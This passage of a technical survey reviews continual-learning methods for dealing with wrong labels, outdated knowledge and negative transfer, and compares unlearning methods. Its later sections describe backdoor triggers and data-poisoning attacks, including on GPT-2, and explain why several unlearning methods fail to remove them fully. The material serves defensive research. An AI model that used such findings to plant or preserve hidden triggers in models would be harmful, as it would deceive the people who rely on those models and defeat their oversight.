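On the worst group, Jeon and colleagues' method did slightly worse than DER++, which is not designed to correct bias. On a second set of eight face tasks, it scored 13.4%, against 18.0% for DER++. Capitani and colleagues ran these tests to compare Jeon and colleagues' method with their own, so they may have tuned it less carefully. They suggest that its generative part is the weakness, because generative models are hard to train on data that keep changing.

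The paper's own method changes which examples are stored rather than relying on forgetting. After a few epochs on each task, it divides the examples into bands by loss and gives each band an equal share of the buffer. Examples that contradict the misleading pattern tend to have high losses, so the buffer holds far more of them than a random sample would. With 1,024 stored examples, accuracy on the worst group was 57.0%, compared with 17.9% for reservoir sampling.

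### What to do with unusual examples

Methods for wrong labels and methods for spurious correlations treat unusual examples in opposite ways. ErrorEraser treats a photograph that doesn't fit its class as probably mislabelled and makes the network forget it, while BiasPruner makes the network learn more from photographs that the biased network gets wrong.

Each method could therefore make the other's problem worse. If most of the seal photographs show seals on ice, those showing seals on beaches have a low density, and ErrorEraser could select them for erasure. If some photographs are mislabelled, BiasPruner's fine-tuning would emphasise them. With its settings, a difficult example can count up to about four times as much as an easy one. Capitani and colleagues' buffer has the same weakness, because mislabelled examples also have high losses early in training, so the method would reserve space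 for them.

Neither density nor loss distinguishes a seal on a beach from a bear labelled "seal". A person usually could at a glance, so checking a hundred of the most unusual examples by hand would be a quick way to decide which kind of method to use.

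## The view that old knowledge should be dropped when it hinders new learning

Another view is that a network should drop old knowledge that causes negative transfer, meaning that it makes a new task harder to learn, whether or not the knowledge was ever wrong. This removes the need to find errors before erasing them. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *AFEC*, give a simple test for negative transfer. It occurs if a network learns the new task worse from its old weights than from random ones.

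This view covers wrong labels, outdated labels, and correct knowledge that hinders new learning. Its main appeal is that nobody has to work out which labels are wrong.

### Conflicting knowledge and wrong knowledge

Knowledge is wrong if it doesn't match the world, and it conflicts with a new task if it makes that task harder to learn. The two often go together, but either can occur without the other.

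| Old knowledge | New task | Is the old knowledge wrong? | Does it hinder the new task? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Otters labelled as beavers | Telling otters from beavers | Yes | Yes |
| Otters labelled as beavers | Telling buses from trucks | Yes | Probably not |
| Last year's list of prohibited products | Applying this year's list | It is now | Yes |
| Braking distances on dry roads | Driving on snow | No | Possibly |

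A method that checks only for conflict would miss the error in the second row and might drop the correct knowledge in the last. Wang, Zhang and colleagues tested a case of conflict without error. They trained a network to place ten kinds of object at set positions around a circle, then trained it on a second task with the positions rearranged. Each arrangement was correct for its own task, but retaining the first made the second harder to learn.

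### Measuring error over a whole lifetime

The usual measures of continual learning test a network on all its old tasks at the end of training. Lanzillotta, Samiei and colleagues (2026), in *To Retain or to Adapt?*, instead use the average lifelong error, a measure from earlier work by Kumar and colleagues:

$$\text{ALE}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{n=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(w_n,\,o_{n+1})\big]$$

Here $w_n$ is the weights after $n$ steps, $o_{n+1}$ is the next example, and $\ell$ is the error on that example. A network that learns each task quickly and then forgets it completely can do well on this measure, as long as the old tasks never return.

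Lanzillotta and colleagues compare two extreme learners. The joint learner has an unlimited memory buffer and trains on a mixture of the current task and all past ones. The independent learner resets its weights at the start of each task and trains only on that task. Both make the same number of updates with the same number of examples per update. On the last of ten equally long tasks, only a tenth of the joint learner's training examples come from the current task.

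Two quantities determine which learner does better on a task:

- **Instability** ($I$) is the joint learner's error on the current task minus the independent learner's, after both have finished learning. It is positive if past tasks pull the joint learner away from the best solution for the current one.
- **Transient error** ($\delta$) is the extra error a learner makes, averaged over the task, before it reaches its final level. It is usually higher for the independent learner, which starts from scratch.

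Each learner's average error on a task is its final error plus its transient error. Subtracting one learner's total from the other's gives the benefit of memory:

$$\text{ALE}_{ind}-\text{ALE}_{joint}=(\delta_{ind}-\delta_{joint})-I$$

### When a head start becomes a burden

The head start from old knowledge helps mostly at the beginning of a task, while the inherited bias raises the error at every step. If the task lasts long enough, the total cost of the bias overtakes the savings. Lanzillotta and colleagues call the point where they are equal the critical task duration:

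$$N_{max}=\frac{\bar\Delta_{ind}-\bar\Delta_{joint}}{\bar I}$$

$\Delta=N\delta$ is the total transient error over a task of $N$ steps, and the bars denote averages across tasks. The result requires that all tasks have the same length, that both learners settle at a stable error (so $\Delta$ grows more slowly than $N$), and that the average instability is positive. If the average instability is zero or negative, there is no task length beyond which memory must become harmful.

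Suppose a head start reduces total error by 30 units, for example by 0.3 per step for the first 100 steps, and the inherited bias adds 0.05 per step. After $30/0.05=600$ steps, the error added by the bias begins to outweigh the reduction from the head start.

| Task length (steps) | Saved by the head start | Cost of the bias | Net benefit | Net benefit per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 30 | 10 | 20 | 0.100 |
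| 600 | 30 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| 1,200 | 30 | 60 | −30 | −0.025 |
| 6,000 | 30 | 300 | −270 | −0.045 |

Under the formula, removing wrong labels from the buffer could also be an alternative to forgetting. If those labels caused half of the bias, removing them would cut the penalty to 0.025 per step and double the critical duration to 1,200 steps. If they caused all of it, there would be no reason to forget once they were removed.

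### How the prediction held up

Lanzillotta and colleagues compared the two learners on three sets of tasks. CLEAR contains photographs of ten classes whose appearance changed gradually between 2004 and 2014. MD5 is a sequence of five unrelated image datasets, and MT10 is a set of ten tasks for a simulated robot arm. The table gives percentage accuracy, or success rate for the robot, averaged over all of the training on the current task, so the figures are lower than final accuracy would be.

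| Tasks | Steps per task | Joint learner | Independent learner | Benefit of memory (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEAR | 3,000 | 68.1 | 46.5 | 21.6 |
| MD5 | 3,000 | 43.0 | 47.0 | −4.0 |
| MT10 | 500 | 27.4 | 51.4 | −24.0 |

Memory helped a lot when the tasks were similar and hurt when they were not. But the results on MD5, MT10 and CLEAR don't show memory going from helpful to harmful as tasks get longer. On MD5 and MT10, memory was already harmful at the shortest length tested. On CLEAR, its benefit shrank to about 9 points at 12,000 steps but stayed positive, as the theory predicts when instability is close to zero.

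In a test closer to the problem of wrong labels, Lanzillotta and colleagues randomly reassigned the labels of some CIFAR-10 training photographs in each task, so the same photograph could have different labels in different tasks. The more labels they reassigned, the less memory helped. Scrambling the pixels in the centre of each photograph caused less instability than reassigning labels. However, the new tasks had reassigned labels too, so the test shows the effect of inconsistent labels rather than the effect of old errors when later labels are correct.

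The choice of learners also limits how far the results apply in practice, because most real systems neither keep all their old data nor reset their weights for each task. Lanzillotta and colleagues leave to future work tests of practical methods and of ordinary training that starts each task from the previous weights. They also state that they have shown only that full retention is not always best, which is different from showing that it is harmful.

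### Remembering only recent tasks

What Lanzillotta and colleagues call the Window algorithm lies between the two extremes. It trains on the latest $W$ tasks, including the current one, and never resets the weights. The best $W$ depends on how the tasks change. If the best solutions stay within a fixed region, the learner should train on all tasks so far. If they move steadily in one direction, it should train only on the current task. If they drift at random, the best window is in between.

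Lanzillotta and colleagues simulated random drift on simple mathematical problems for which they could calculate the best window, which nobody could do for a real stream of photographs. The best window was 173 tasks when each task lasted one step, 17 for ten steps, two for 100 and one for 1,000. With the best window, the algorithm matched or beat both extreme learners at every task length.

The window selects by age, so it would eventually remove an old error, along with correct labels of the same age. It would keep any errors in the most recent tasks.

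### AFEC and the model from biology

AFEC is an early method for deliberately forgetting knowledge that interferes with a new task. Wang, Zhang and colleagues modelled it on how animals learn from experiences that conflict with earlier ones. On their account, the brain first forms extra connections between nerve cells for the new experience and keeps the old ones. It then prunes old and new connections back to the original number.

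AFEC imitates this in two stages. It first trains a temporary set of weights on the new task alone, without any penalty for departing from the old weights. It then trains the main network with the loss

$$L(w)=L_B(w)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_{A,i}\,(w_i-w_{A,i})^2+\frac{\lambda_e}{2}\sum_i F_{e,i}\,(w_i-w_{e,i})^2$$

The first two terms, the loss on the new task and a pull towards the old weights, come from EWC. The third term pulls each weight towards its value in the temporary network, $w_{e,i}$, more strongly where that weight matters more to the new task. AFEC then discards the temporary weights, so it adds computation but no lasting storage.

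The third term comes from weakening what EWC remembers. EWC starts the new task from $p(w\mid A)$, the probability distribution over the weights given the old task's data. AFEC replaces it with

$$\frac{p(w\mid A)^{1-\beta}\;p(w)^{\beta}}{Z}$$

where $p(w)$ is the distribution before any training and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. With a forgetting factor $\beta$ of 0, the network remembers everything and AFEC is the same as EWC. As $\beta$ approaches 1, the old task loses all influence. In the loss, $\lambda_e$ is proportional to $\beta/(1-\beta)$.

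In the earlier one-weight example, EWC held a weight at 0.68 when the old value was 0.6 and the right value was 1.0. If AFEC adds a pull of strength 5 towards 1.0, the weight ends at

$$\frac{1\times1.0+4\times0.6+5\times1.0}{1+4+5}=0.84$$

AFEC leaves 40% of the original error, compared with 80% under EWC. With a single weight, weakening EWC's penalty could produce the same result. But in a full network, AFEC can loosen the weights that matter to the new task while leaving others protected.

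### What AFEC improved

On the task of placing objects around a circle, AFEC averaged 75.7% accuracy over two conflicting arrangements, compared with 71.9% for EWC. These results are for ResNet10, one of the four types of network tested. Wang, Zhang and colleagues also compared the methods on three sequences of photograph tasks, in which old knowledge ranged from relatively harmful to relatively helpful. The network was told which task each photograph came from. The table gives final accuracy in per cent.

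| Sequence of tasks | Effect of old knowledge | EWC | AFEC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, one theme per task | Most harmful | 51.7 | 55.2 |
| CIFAR-100, classes grouped at random | Intermediate | 69.2 | 72.3 |
| Two large CIFAR-10 tasks, then CIFAR-100 | Most helpful | 77.8 | 81.3 |

AFEC improved learning on new tasks without noticeably more forgetting than EWC. But the gain is about the same in all three rows, and it should be largest in the first if AFEC worked only by removing interference. Some of the improvement may come from combining two separately trained solutions, which could help even when they don't conflict.

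Atari games provide stronger evidence of interference. When an unprotected network learned eight games in turn, starting from the old weights gave it 31% to 54% less reward than starting from random weights, depending on the order of the games. AFEC raised EWC's reward on new games by 28% to 51%. The games conflicted because the correct moves in one are often useless in another, but none of the data was wrong.

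### Detecting harm before unlearning

AFEC applies the same forgetting factor whether or not a new task conflicts with the old ones. *Detect, Decide, Unlearn* (Wang, Benavides-Prado and Koh, 2026) introduced DEDUCE, which first checks for negative transfer. Papernotes' summary of the paper describes two ways of checking.

One compares the network's actual error on the new task with an estimate of how high that error should be, given the old knowledge:

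$$\hat E_{old}+|1-2\hat\epsilon_d|+c\,|\text{LEEP}|$$

The first term is the error on old tasks. In the second, $\hat\epsilon_d$ is the error rate of a classifier trained to tell old inputs from new ones, so the term is large when the inputs are easy to tell apart. LEEP measures how well the old network's outputs predict the new labels, and $c$ is a scaling factor. Suppose the three terms are 0.10, 0.20 and 0.15, which add up to 0.45. If the actual error is 0.55, it exceeds that total, so DEDUCE treats the old knowledge as harmful. This is only a rule of thumb, because a difficult task or wrong labels can also cause a high error.

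The other check compares the gradient on the memory buffer, $g_{old}$, with the gradient on the current batch, $g_{new}$. DEDUCE reports a conflict when

$$\frac{g_{old}\cdot g_{new}}{\|g_{old}\|\,\|g_{new}\|}\le\epsilon$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tolerance between −1 and 0. For the gradients (2, 1) and (−1, 1), the left side is −0.32, which counts as a conflict at a tolerance of 0 but not at −0.5. A tolerance of 0 worked best. This check works batch by batch, whereas the first needs a full pass through the new task's data.

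If the check finds a conflict, the local module makes an unlearning update before the network trains on the batch. This update raises the loss on the current batch and mostly changes weights that matter little to old tasks, as measured by the Fisher information. The network then trains on the batch as usual, with an EWC-like penalty. If there is no conflict, the local module does nothing.

The global module runs throughout training. It resets a small share of the units that have contributed little to the network's output and were not important to earlier tasks, which frees capacity for new learning. Newly reset units get time to develop before they can be reset again.

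This design doesn't identify which old knowledge is at fault. The local module is based on the assumption that interference lies in weights that matter little to old tasks. But a network may need important weights to reproduce a wrong label, and the module would then protect those weights.

### What DEDUCE improved

Wang, Benavides-Prado and Koh report an average gain of up to 4.55% over existing methods. According to Papernotes, they added DEDUCE to nine methods: oEWC (an online version of EWC), A-GEM, plain replay, DER++, HAL, PCR, OnPro, MOSE and STAR. Weaker methods tended to gain the most. In class-incremental learning on CIFAR-100, for example, HAL rose from 11.6% to 24.8%, while DER++ rose from 36.8% to 39.8%.

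Adding the modules to DER++ one at a time gave a mixed picture. The table shows accuracy in per cent in class-incremental learning.

| Version | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| DER++ alone | 36.8 | 15.6 |
| With the local module | 39.4 | 16.6 |
| With the global module | 37.7 | 16.3 |
| With both | 39.8 | 22.1 |

On CIFAR-100, the local module provided most of the gain. On TinyImageNet, each module alone added a point or less, but together they added 6.5 points. The freed capacity may be useful only once the local module has reduced interference, though these figures can't confirm this. The tests also don't show whether DEDUCE removes errors, because they used standard benchmark labels.

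### Replacing outdated examples in the buffer

Old examples can become misleading even if their labels were correct when stored. A network that learned what cats look like from photographs of kittens may later have to recognise adult cats. Ashrafee, Kozal and colleagues (2026), in *Holistic Continual Learning under Concept Drift with Adaptive Memory Realignment*, address this by changing the buffer of stored examples.

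When an old class reappears, their method uses a separate, already trained network to measure its prediction uncertainty on the stored examples and on the new ones. It then finds the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions of uncertainty. For example, if 80% of the stored cats but only 30% of the new ones have an uncertainty below 0.5, the gap at 0.5 is 50 percentage points. If the largest gap exceeds a threshold, the method deletes every stored example of that class and refills the slots with new ones.

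Ashrafee and colleagues simulated such changes by heavily altering the images of all old classes partway through training. The table gives final accuracy in per cent for plain replay on CIFAR-10. Full relearning uses all 5,000 new labelled photographs per class.

| Buffer size | No change | One change, no response | One change, buffer refilled | One change, full relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
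| 500 | 34.4 | 32.4 | 51.9 | 56.0 |
| 5,000 | 66.2 | 47.6 | 73.9 | 75.3 |

Refilling the buffer worked nearly as well as full relearning and used far fewer new labels, 125 per class for the small buffer and 1,250 for the large one. The change lowered accuracy by 19 points with the large buffer and by two with the small one. Ashrafee and colleagues suggest that a large buffer keeps reinforcing the outdated examples. The large buffer was still more accurate overall.

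Deleting old examples doesn't explain all of the gain. The networks that made no response also received no new labels for the changed classes, so the comparison combines the effects of forgetting and of new data. A version that added the new examples while keeping the old ones would help separate the two effects.

Replacement can also lower accuracy when the buffer is too small for the number of classes. On TinyImageNet with 500 buffer slots and two changes, it reduced the accuracy of one replay method, SER, from 10.7% to 7.3%.

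### A test with wrong labels in earlier tasks

The federated-learning experiments in *Accurate Forgetting for Heterogeneous Federated Continual Learning* (Wuerkaixi, Cui and colleagues, 2024) bear more directly on errors. In federated learning, several organisations train a shared model without sharing their data. For example, hospitals might each train a copy on their own patients' data, and a server would then average the copies. If one hospital's labels are wrong, a method that preserves the shared model's old knowledge can pass the errors on to the other hospitals.

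Wuerkaixi and colleagues had eight participants each learn six tasks in distinguishing two kinds of handwritten character. They gave some participants random labels in the first three tasks, then measured accuracy only on the last three, where every label was correct. Methods designed to retain old knowledge did worse than plain averaging, which has no protection against forgetting. The accuracy of these methods also fell quickly as more participants had wrong labels.

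Wuerkaixi and colleagues' own method did better than all of these and was relatively stable as the errors increased. Like ErrorEraser, it uses a normalizing flow to generate features that represent earlier tasks. ErrorEraser looks for examples that are atypical of their label, whereas this method checks how probable each old feature would be among the features of the current tasks. It gives less weight to improbable features, on the assumption that they are more likely to do harm.

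This is good evidence that retaining errors can hurt later learning, but weaker evidence that the method recognises errors, because correct knowledge about an unrelated task would also look improbable. The score excludes the first three tasks, so it doesn't measure any harm from forgetting them, including harm to participants whose labels were correct throughout.

### The case for keeping old knowledge

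The most practical objection to dropping old knowledge is that an old task may return. If a driving system forgets how to handle snow because that knowledge interferes with driving on dry roads, it has to relearn the skill next winter. The average lifelong error includes the errors made during relearning, and the analysis by Lanzillotta and colleagues favours keeping everything when tasks stay within a fixed region. But an average gives little weight to rare events. If snow accounts for 1% of driving, a system could fail badly in snow and still have a low average error, which would be unacceptable if those failures caused accidents.

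It can also be hard to tell in advance what will be useful. Ashrafee and colleagues acknowledge that their method may discard relevant examples when a class appears in a new form but its old form still occurs. For example, a buffer that replaced all its kittens with adult cats would do little to help a model recognize kittens later.

Defenders of retention can also object that a conflict between old and new knowledge isn't evidence that either is false. The two arrangements of objects around a circle are both correct, and a network that knows which task it is doing could keep both, either in separate parts of the network or through less drastic forms of protection. The method in *Interference and Retention in Continual Learning* (Störk, 2026) matched the strongest comparable methods without replay when tasks were dissimilar. When tasks were similar enough to help each other, it did better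 than a method that always shields old knowledge from new updates. Deleting old knowledge is also risky. Adhikari, Kumaravelu and Srijith (2025) found in *An Unlearning Framework for Continual Learning* that conventional unlearning methods can damage the tasks a continual learner is supposed to keep.

The most serious objection, as far as errors are concerned, is that the new data may be wrong. Suppose a network has learned to recognise otters correctly, and the next task labels them as beavers. The gradients for the old and new labels then point in opposing directions. The dot product $g_{old}\cdot g_{new}$ would be the same if the old labels were the wrong ones, so DEDUCE's gradient check can't identify which labels are wrong. Adaptive Memory Realignment has a similar weakness. A batch of mislabelled photographs could look like a real change in the class, and the method would then replace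 good examples with bad ones.

The one-weight example shows how AFEC can do damage when the new data are wrong. Suppose the old value of 1.0 is correct and the new data pull the weight towards 0.6. EWC holds the weight at 0.92, but AFEC, with the same settings as before, lets it fall to 0.76 because its temporary network has also learned the error.

Supporters of dropping old knowledge can correctly reply that those who retain it make the opposite mistake of trusting old data without checking it. But both sides, like the defenders of filters, still need outside evidence about which data are better. Until they have it, keeping a copy of the old weights and buffer would at least let them reverse a mistaken decision to forget.

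## Whether erased errors are really gone, and what is lost with them

An error can be gone in three senses, and each needs a separate test. The model may no longer give the wrong answer, the wrong answer may be hard to bring back, or the model may match one that never trained on the error.

| Claim | How to test it | What could go undetected |
|---|---|---|
| The model no longer shows the error | Compare its answers with the true labels, on the mislabelled examples and on new ones | Errors still stored in the weights |
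| The error is hard to recover | Try to bring it back, by training briefly on a few old examples, changing the prompt or undoing part of the weight change | Errors that some untried method would recover |
| The model matches one never trained on the error | Retrain without the error and compare the two models, or prove a limit on the difference | Similar errors in the remaining data |

Very little training may be enough to bring back what a model seems to have forgotten. *Real-Time Detection and Quantitative Analysis of Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning* (Wang, 2025) describes earlier work in which training on 50 to 100 examples for one to three epochs often restored abilities that a language model seemed to have lost. Wang calls such forgetting spurious if the model's internal representations of the old task have barely changed.

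### Facts that disappear and return

A model can also regain lost knowledge without any reminder. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, researchers trained a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, on invented biographies of 4,000 people. Each biography gave six facts, such as the person's hometown and employer. The researchers split the possible answers for each fact into two halves, using one half for the people in group A and the other for those in group B. Once the network knew every fact, they trained it only on 500 new people, whose answers all came from group B's half.

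Recall of group A's facts fell to 53% within 30 steps, rose to 93% and then slowly declined to 75%, although the network was not trained on those facts again. In a version of the network without feed-forward layers, recall fell to 12%. Yet for 86% of group A's facts, the correct answer still ranked first among the answers in A's half. The network still stored the facts, but answers from the other half scored higher than the correct ones. When the new people's answers came from both halves, recall declined slowly instead of collapsing.

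The researchers explain this with a simplified model of memory. Questions such as "The hometown of this person is" differ only in the name, so the network represents them similarly. The model splits the input for fact $i$ into a part $\mu$ that all facts share and a part $e_i$ specific to that fact:

$$k_i=\sqrt{\alpha}\,\mu+\sqrt{1-\alpha}\,e_i$$

A larger $\alpha$ means that the facts have more in common. Training on new facts then also moves the internal representation $h_a$ of every old fact, at a rate of about

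$$\dot h_a\approx-\alpha\,\bar\delta$$

where $\bar\delta$ is the average error gradient from the new facts. Nothing on the right-hand side depends on which old fact it is, so all the old representations shift together, towards the half that contains the new answers. Group A's answers lose to those answers, but their order relative to one another hardly changes.

The recovery comes from normalization, a step that rescales each representation to a fixed length before the network produces an answer. Suppose the part of a representation that is specific to one fact has size 1, and the shared shift grows from 0 to 3 at right angles to it. After rescaling, the specific part falls from 100% of the length to $1/\sqrt{1^2+3^2}$, or 32%. Early on, this lowers the training loss because the specific parts for the new people still point to wrong answers. Once the network has learned the new people's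 facts, those parts point to the right answers, so shrinking them raises the loss. Training then reduces the shift for both old and new facts, and group A's answers return. In the simplified model without normalization, accuracy on the old facts collapsed and never recovered.

The shift comes first because it is much easier to learn. With $n$ new facts, the error on one fact changes that fact's representation with a weight of $1/n$, while the part the errors share has a weight of $\alpha$. In the simulations, $n$ was 128 and $\alpha$ was 0.5, so the shared part had 64 times the weight.

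The slow decline at the end has a different cause. Each new fact also slightly moves the old facts whose specific parts resemble its own. These changes differ from fact to fact and accumulate, so reversing the shared shift doesn't repair them. Replay helped much more with the shared shift than with these changes. In the simplified model, replaying 16 of the 128 old facts raised the other facts' lowest recall from 17% to 50%, but their final recall only from 54% to 62%.

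### Restoring facts by removing one direction from each weight update

The researchers then tested OLMo 2 1B, a language model already trained on ordinary text. They tracked 422 facts, 87% of which it recalled at the start. In one run, they trained it on 250 invented people with randomly chosen employers, birthplaces, citizenships and languages. In another, they trained it on 1,415 real facts about which company makes which product.

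At several points they calculated how much each of the model's 112 main weight matrices had changed. Any such change can be written as a sum of simple parts, in order of size:

$$W(t)-W(0)=\sigma_1u_1v_1^\top+\sigma_2u_2v_2^\top+\dots$$

They subtracted only the first part, which made up about 15% of the squared size of a typical change, and tested the edited model. The table gives recall in per cent.

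| New facts and training steps | Old facts, as trained | Old facts, edited | New facts, as trained | New facts, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented people, 80 steps | 28 | 77 | 3 | 1 |
| Invented people, 400 steps | 38 | 70 | 90 | 40 |
| Real products, 80 steps | 73 | 88 | 46 | 25 |
| Real products, 400 steps | 55 | 79 | 100 | 66 |

Subtracting a random direction of the same size changed nothing. The edited model lost some of the new facts, but the edit did more than return it to an earlier point in training. When both models recalled 66% of the product facts, the edited model recalled 79% of the old facts, compared with 72% for the unedited model.

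With real products, the old facts didn't return on their own. The researchers suggest that a product's type is a clue to its maker, so the shared shift keeps helping with the new facts and training never reverses it. The two sets of new facts also differ in other ways, and the researchers tested only this pretrained model.

### From true facts to wrong ones

The experiments tracked only correct answers, so applying their results to errors is an inference. But the mechanism doesn't depend on whether a stored answer is true. A wrong answer that disappears at the start of a new task may still be in the weights and may return as training continues. Anyone who tested the model only before the answer returned would wrongly conclude that the error was gone.

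In class-incremental learning, all the new labels lie outside the old classes, which is one of the conditions for such a collapse. A shared shift towards the new classes would hide right and wrong labels together, and reversing it would bring both back. When later data include the same animals with correct labels, they directly contradict the error, whereas the new biographies never contradicted the old facts. Random errors may also be less durable than those biographical facts. A network memorises a wrong label through details of one photograph, and the slow, fact-specific damage might destroy that memory first. To test this, researchers could give some people in the first set of biographies wrong employers, then track both the wrong and the true answers.

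### Removing bad data when only some of it is known

In *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) tested how well machine unlearning removes the effects of bad training data, since people who discover such data usually find only part of it. They damaged image datasets in two ways. In one test, they turned a few corner pixels white in 1% of the training images and gave all of those images the same label. The network learned to give that label whenever the white mark (a backdoor trigger) appeared. In the other, they swapped the labels of half the cats and half the dogs in CIFAR-10. They then identified between 10% and 100% of the bad examples for each unlearning method, and measured accuracy on new images with the trigger, or on new cats and dogs.

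Retraining from scratch without the identified examples is the usual standard for unlearning, but it had no effect on the trigger even when 80% of the marked images were identified. On CIFAR-10, the remaining 100 images, or 0.2% of the data, were enough for the network to learn the trigger again. With cats and dogs, retraining helped steadily more as the identified share rose.

Selective Synaptic Dampening (SSD) did far better on the trigger. It compares how much each weight matters to the identified bad examples with how much it matters to the other data, and shrinks the weights with the highest ratios. It removed the trigger even when only 10% of the marked images had been identified, but it didn't help with the confusion between cats and dogs. Goel and colleagues found that a few weights had extremely high ratios for the trigger, while the confusion between cats and dogs was spread over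 many weights.

Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues (2025), in *Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)*, add that it matters how regular the errors are, as well as what share of them has been discovered. The network can relearn the whole pattern of a regular error, such as a trigger, from a few remaining examples, while a remaining random error mostly affects only its own photograph.

Their method, REM, adds spare units to the trained network and works in three stages:

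1. It raises the loss on the identified errors in the original part of the network until that part no longer gives the wrong labels.
2. It trains the enlarged network on all the data, including the errors. All the identified errors use the same path through the spare units, which encourages the network to store the errors there.
3. It deletes the spare units.

They tested REM on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 bad images, using three types of corruption: random label swaps, swaps between two classes, and a trigger. The table averages the results over all three types and over ten settings in which 10% to 100% of the bad images had been identified. The middle column shows the share of bad training images that the network classifies correctly, which is $c$ in the earlier worked example.

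| Method | Bad images given their true label (%) | Accuracy on clean test images (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 35.3 | 89.9 |
| Retraining without the identified errors | 53.6 | 90.5 |
| Potion | 49.4 | 53.1 |
| Gradient ascent on the identified errors | 64.0 | 87.0 |
| REM | 81.2 | 90.5 |

Retraining does badly here because some errors remain in the data in nine of the ten settings. Specialised methods can also fail badly on errors they weren't made for, as Potion does. Schoepf and Foster (2024) designed Potion to remove triggers, and on that task it cut the average accuracy loss from SSD's 5.68% to 1.41%.

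Another option is to find more of the bad data first. *Using Influence Functions to Unlearn Poisons* describes how to trace a model's wrong answer back to the training examples responsible and retrain without them.

### Traces that remain when all the bad data is known

Even when every bad example is known, unlearning doesn't always undo the damage. An early study, *Machine Unlearning of Features and Labels* (2021), found that unlearning could correct the effect of some flipped labels, but none of its methods sufficiently reversed the effect of 10,000.

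Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, ran a broader test of eight unlearning methods on an image classifier and the language model GPT-2. None of the methods removed every type of poison, even when given all the poisoned examples and up to 10% of the computation used in the original training.

The results depended heavily on the attack. After an attack that used 1,250 poisoned images to lower overall accuracy, the classifier's accuracy was 69.6%. Ten epochs of further training on clean data raised it to 86.7%, close to the 89.2% from retraining. But the same further training typically failed against an attack that made the model misclassify particular images. Gradient ascent on the poisoned images reduced the effect of this targeted attack on the classifier, but after the general attack it reduced the classifier's accuracy to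 chance.

Pawelczyk and colleagues also devised a test of whether a model matches one that never saw the bad data. They added faint random noise $\xi$ to some training images and kept a record of it. After unlearning, they computed

$$I=\frac{g\cdot\xi}{\epsilon\,\|g\|}$$

where $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels of the original image and $\epsilon$ is the size of the noise. For a model that never trained on the noise, $I$ averages zero, so a higher average reveals a trace. None of the methods removed the trace completely. A standard membership test, which guesses that a model trained on an example if its loss is low, had suggested that most of them succeeded.

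The failures may have two causes, both checked on simple linear models. Poisoned examples move the weights further than clean ones do, and in directions almost at right angles to the gradients from clean data. Training on clean data therefore removes little of the damage. If ordinary labelling errors behaved like this, part of their effect would remain after later tasks with correct labels. But attackers design poisons to do as much harm as possible, so ordinary errors may be easier to remove.

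An unlearned model sometimes can't be made to match one retrained without the forgotten examples, even when the data contained no errors. According to *The Unseen Threat* (2026), testing the two models on slightly altered copies of those examples can still reveal a difference. This matters for privacy, but not for correcting labels, as long as the difference doesn't affect the model's answers.

### Certified removal from a continual learner

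A proof could replace these tests. In *The Forgetting-Retention Dilemma*, Hu, Duan and Zhang (2026) present what they describe as the first theory of certified unlearning for continual learning. In their setting, a model learns one task after another, with a penalty of strength $\lambda$ for moving its weights away from their previous values. It must then remove the influence of particular past tasks on request.

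Let $F$ be the average loss on the tasks to keep. Let $w_u$ be the weights after removal, $w_r$ the weights from learning only the kept tasks in sequence, and $w^*$ the best possible weights. The total error then divides into two parts:

$$F(w_u)-F(w^*)=\underbrace{F(w_r)-F(w^*)}_{\text{learning error}}+\underbrace{F(w_u)-F(w_r)}_{\text{unlearning loss}}$$

Learning error comes from learning in sequence and includes ordinary forgetting, while unlearning loss comes from removing the task imperfectly. If $F(w_u)$, $F(w_r)$ and $F(w^*)$ are 0.34, 0.30 and 0.20, the learning error is $F(w_r) - F(w^*) = 0.10$ and the unlearning loss is $F(w_u) - F(w_r) = 0.04$.

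The penalty affects both. Hu and colleagues prove that after $k$ further tasks, the influence of a removed task on the weights is at most

$$\frac{L}{\lambda}\left(\frac{\lambda}{\mu+\lambda}\right)^k$$

where $L$ limits the slope of the loss and $\mu$ is its smallest curvature. With $L$ and $\mu$ both equal to 1, the limits are:

| Penalty $\lambda$ | Just after the task | After 5 more tasks | After 10 more tasks |
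|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.031 | 0.001 |
| 9 | 0.11 | 0.066 | 0.039 |

A strong penalty limits what the bad task can do at first, but makes its influence last much longer. The penalty that best protects old tasks can therefore be a poor choice for later removal. (When the curvature can be negative, the influence need not fade at all.)

**Gradient-based removal** relies on this fading. It makes no correction, and simply adds random noise to the published weights. The noise is large enough that an observer can hardly tell whether the model ever learned the removed task. More precisely, for any set of possible weights, the probability $P$ of publishing weights in that set satisfies

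$$P_{unlearned}\le e^{\varepsilon}P_{retrained}+\delta$$

and the same holds with the two swapped, where smaller $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ mean a stricter guarantee. The method needs no stored records, but a recent task still has a lot of influence and requires a lot of noise. It also suits privacy better than correction, because noise conceals an error's influence without reversing it.

**Hessian-based removal** stores the change that each task made to the weights and an approximate Hessian for that task, which is a table of how sharply the loss curves in each direction. When asked to remove a task, the method calculates how much of that task's change remains after the later tasks and reverses that part.

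In the earlier one-weight example, a noisy task moved a weight from 1.0 to 0.6. Two clean tasks with a constant penalty of 4 then moved it to 0.68 and 0.744. Each clean task has a curvature of 1, so it leaves $4/(1+4)$, or 80%, of the earlier change. The correction is therefore $0.4\times0.8\times0.8=0.256$, and adding it to 0.744 gives 1.0, the value the weight would have had without the noisy task. In a real network the correction is approximate, because the curvature changes as the weights move.

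Hu and colleagues compared the methods on CIFAR-100, split into 30 tasks. They trained only the final layers of a network that had already learned general image features.

| Method | Time (seconds) | Peak memory (MB) | Distance from retrained weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 951 | 932 | 0 |
| Hessian-based, detailed approximation | 269 | 5,679 | 0.0087 |
| Hessian-based, one number per weight | 284 | 1,130 | 0.0094 |
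| The same, discarding older records | 278 | 1,114 | 0.0451 |
| Gradient-based | 261 | 974 | 0.0835 |

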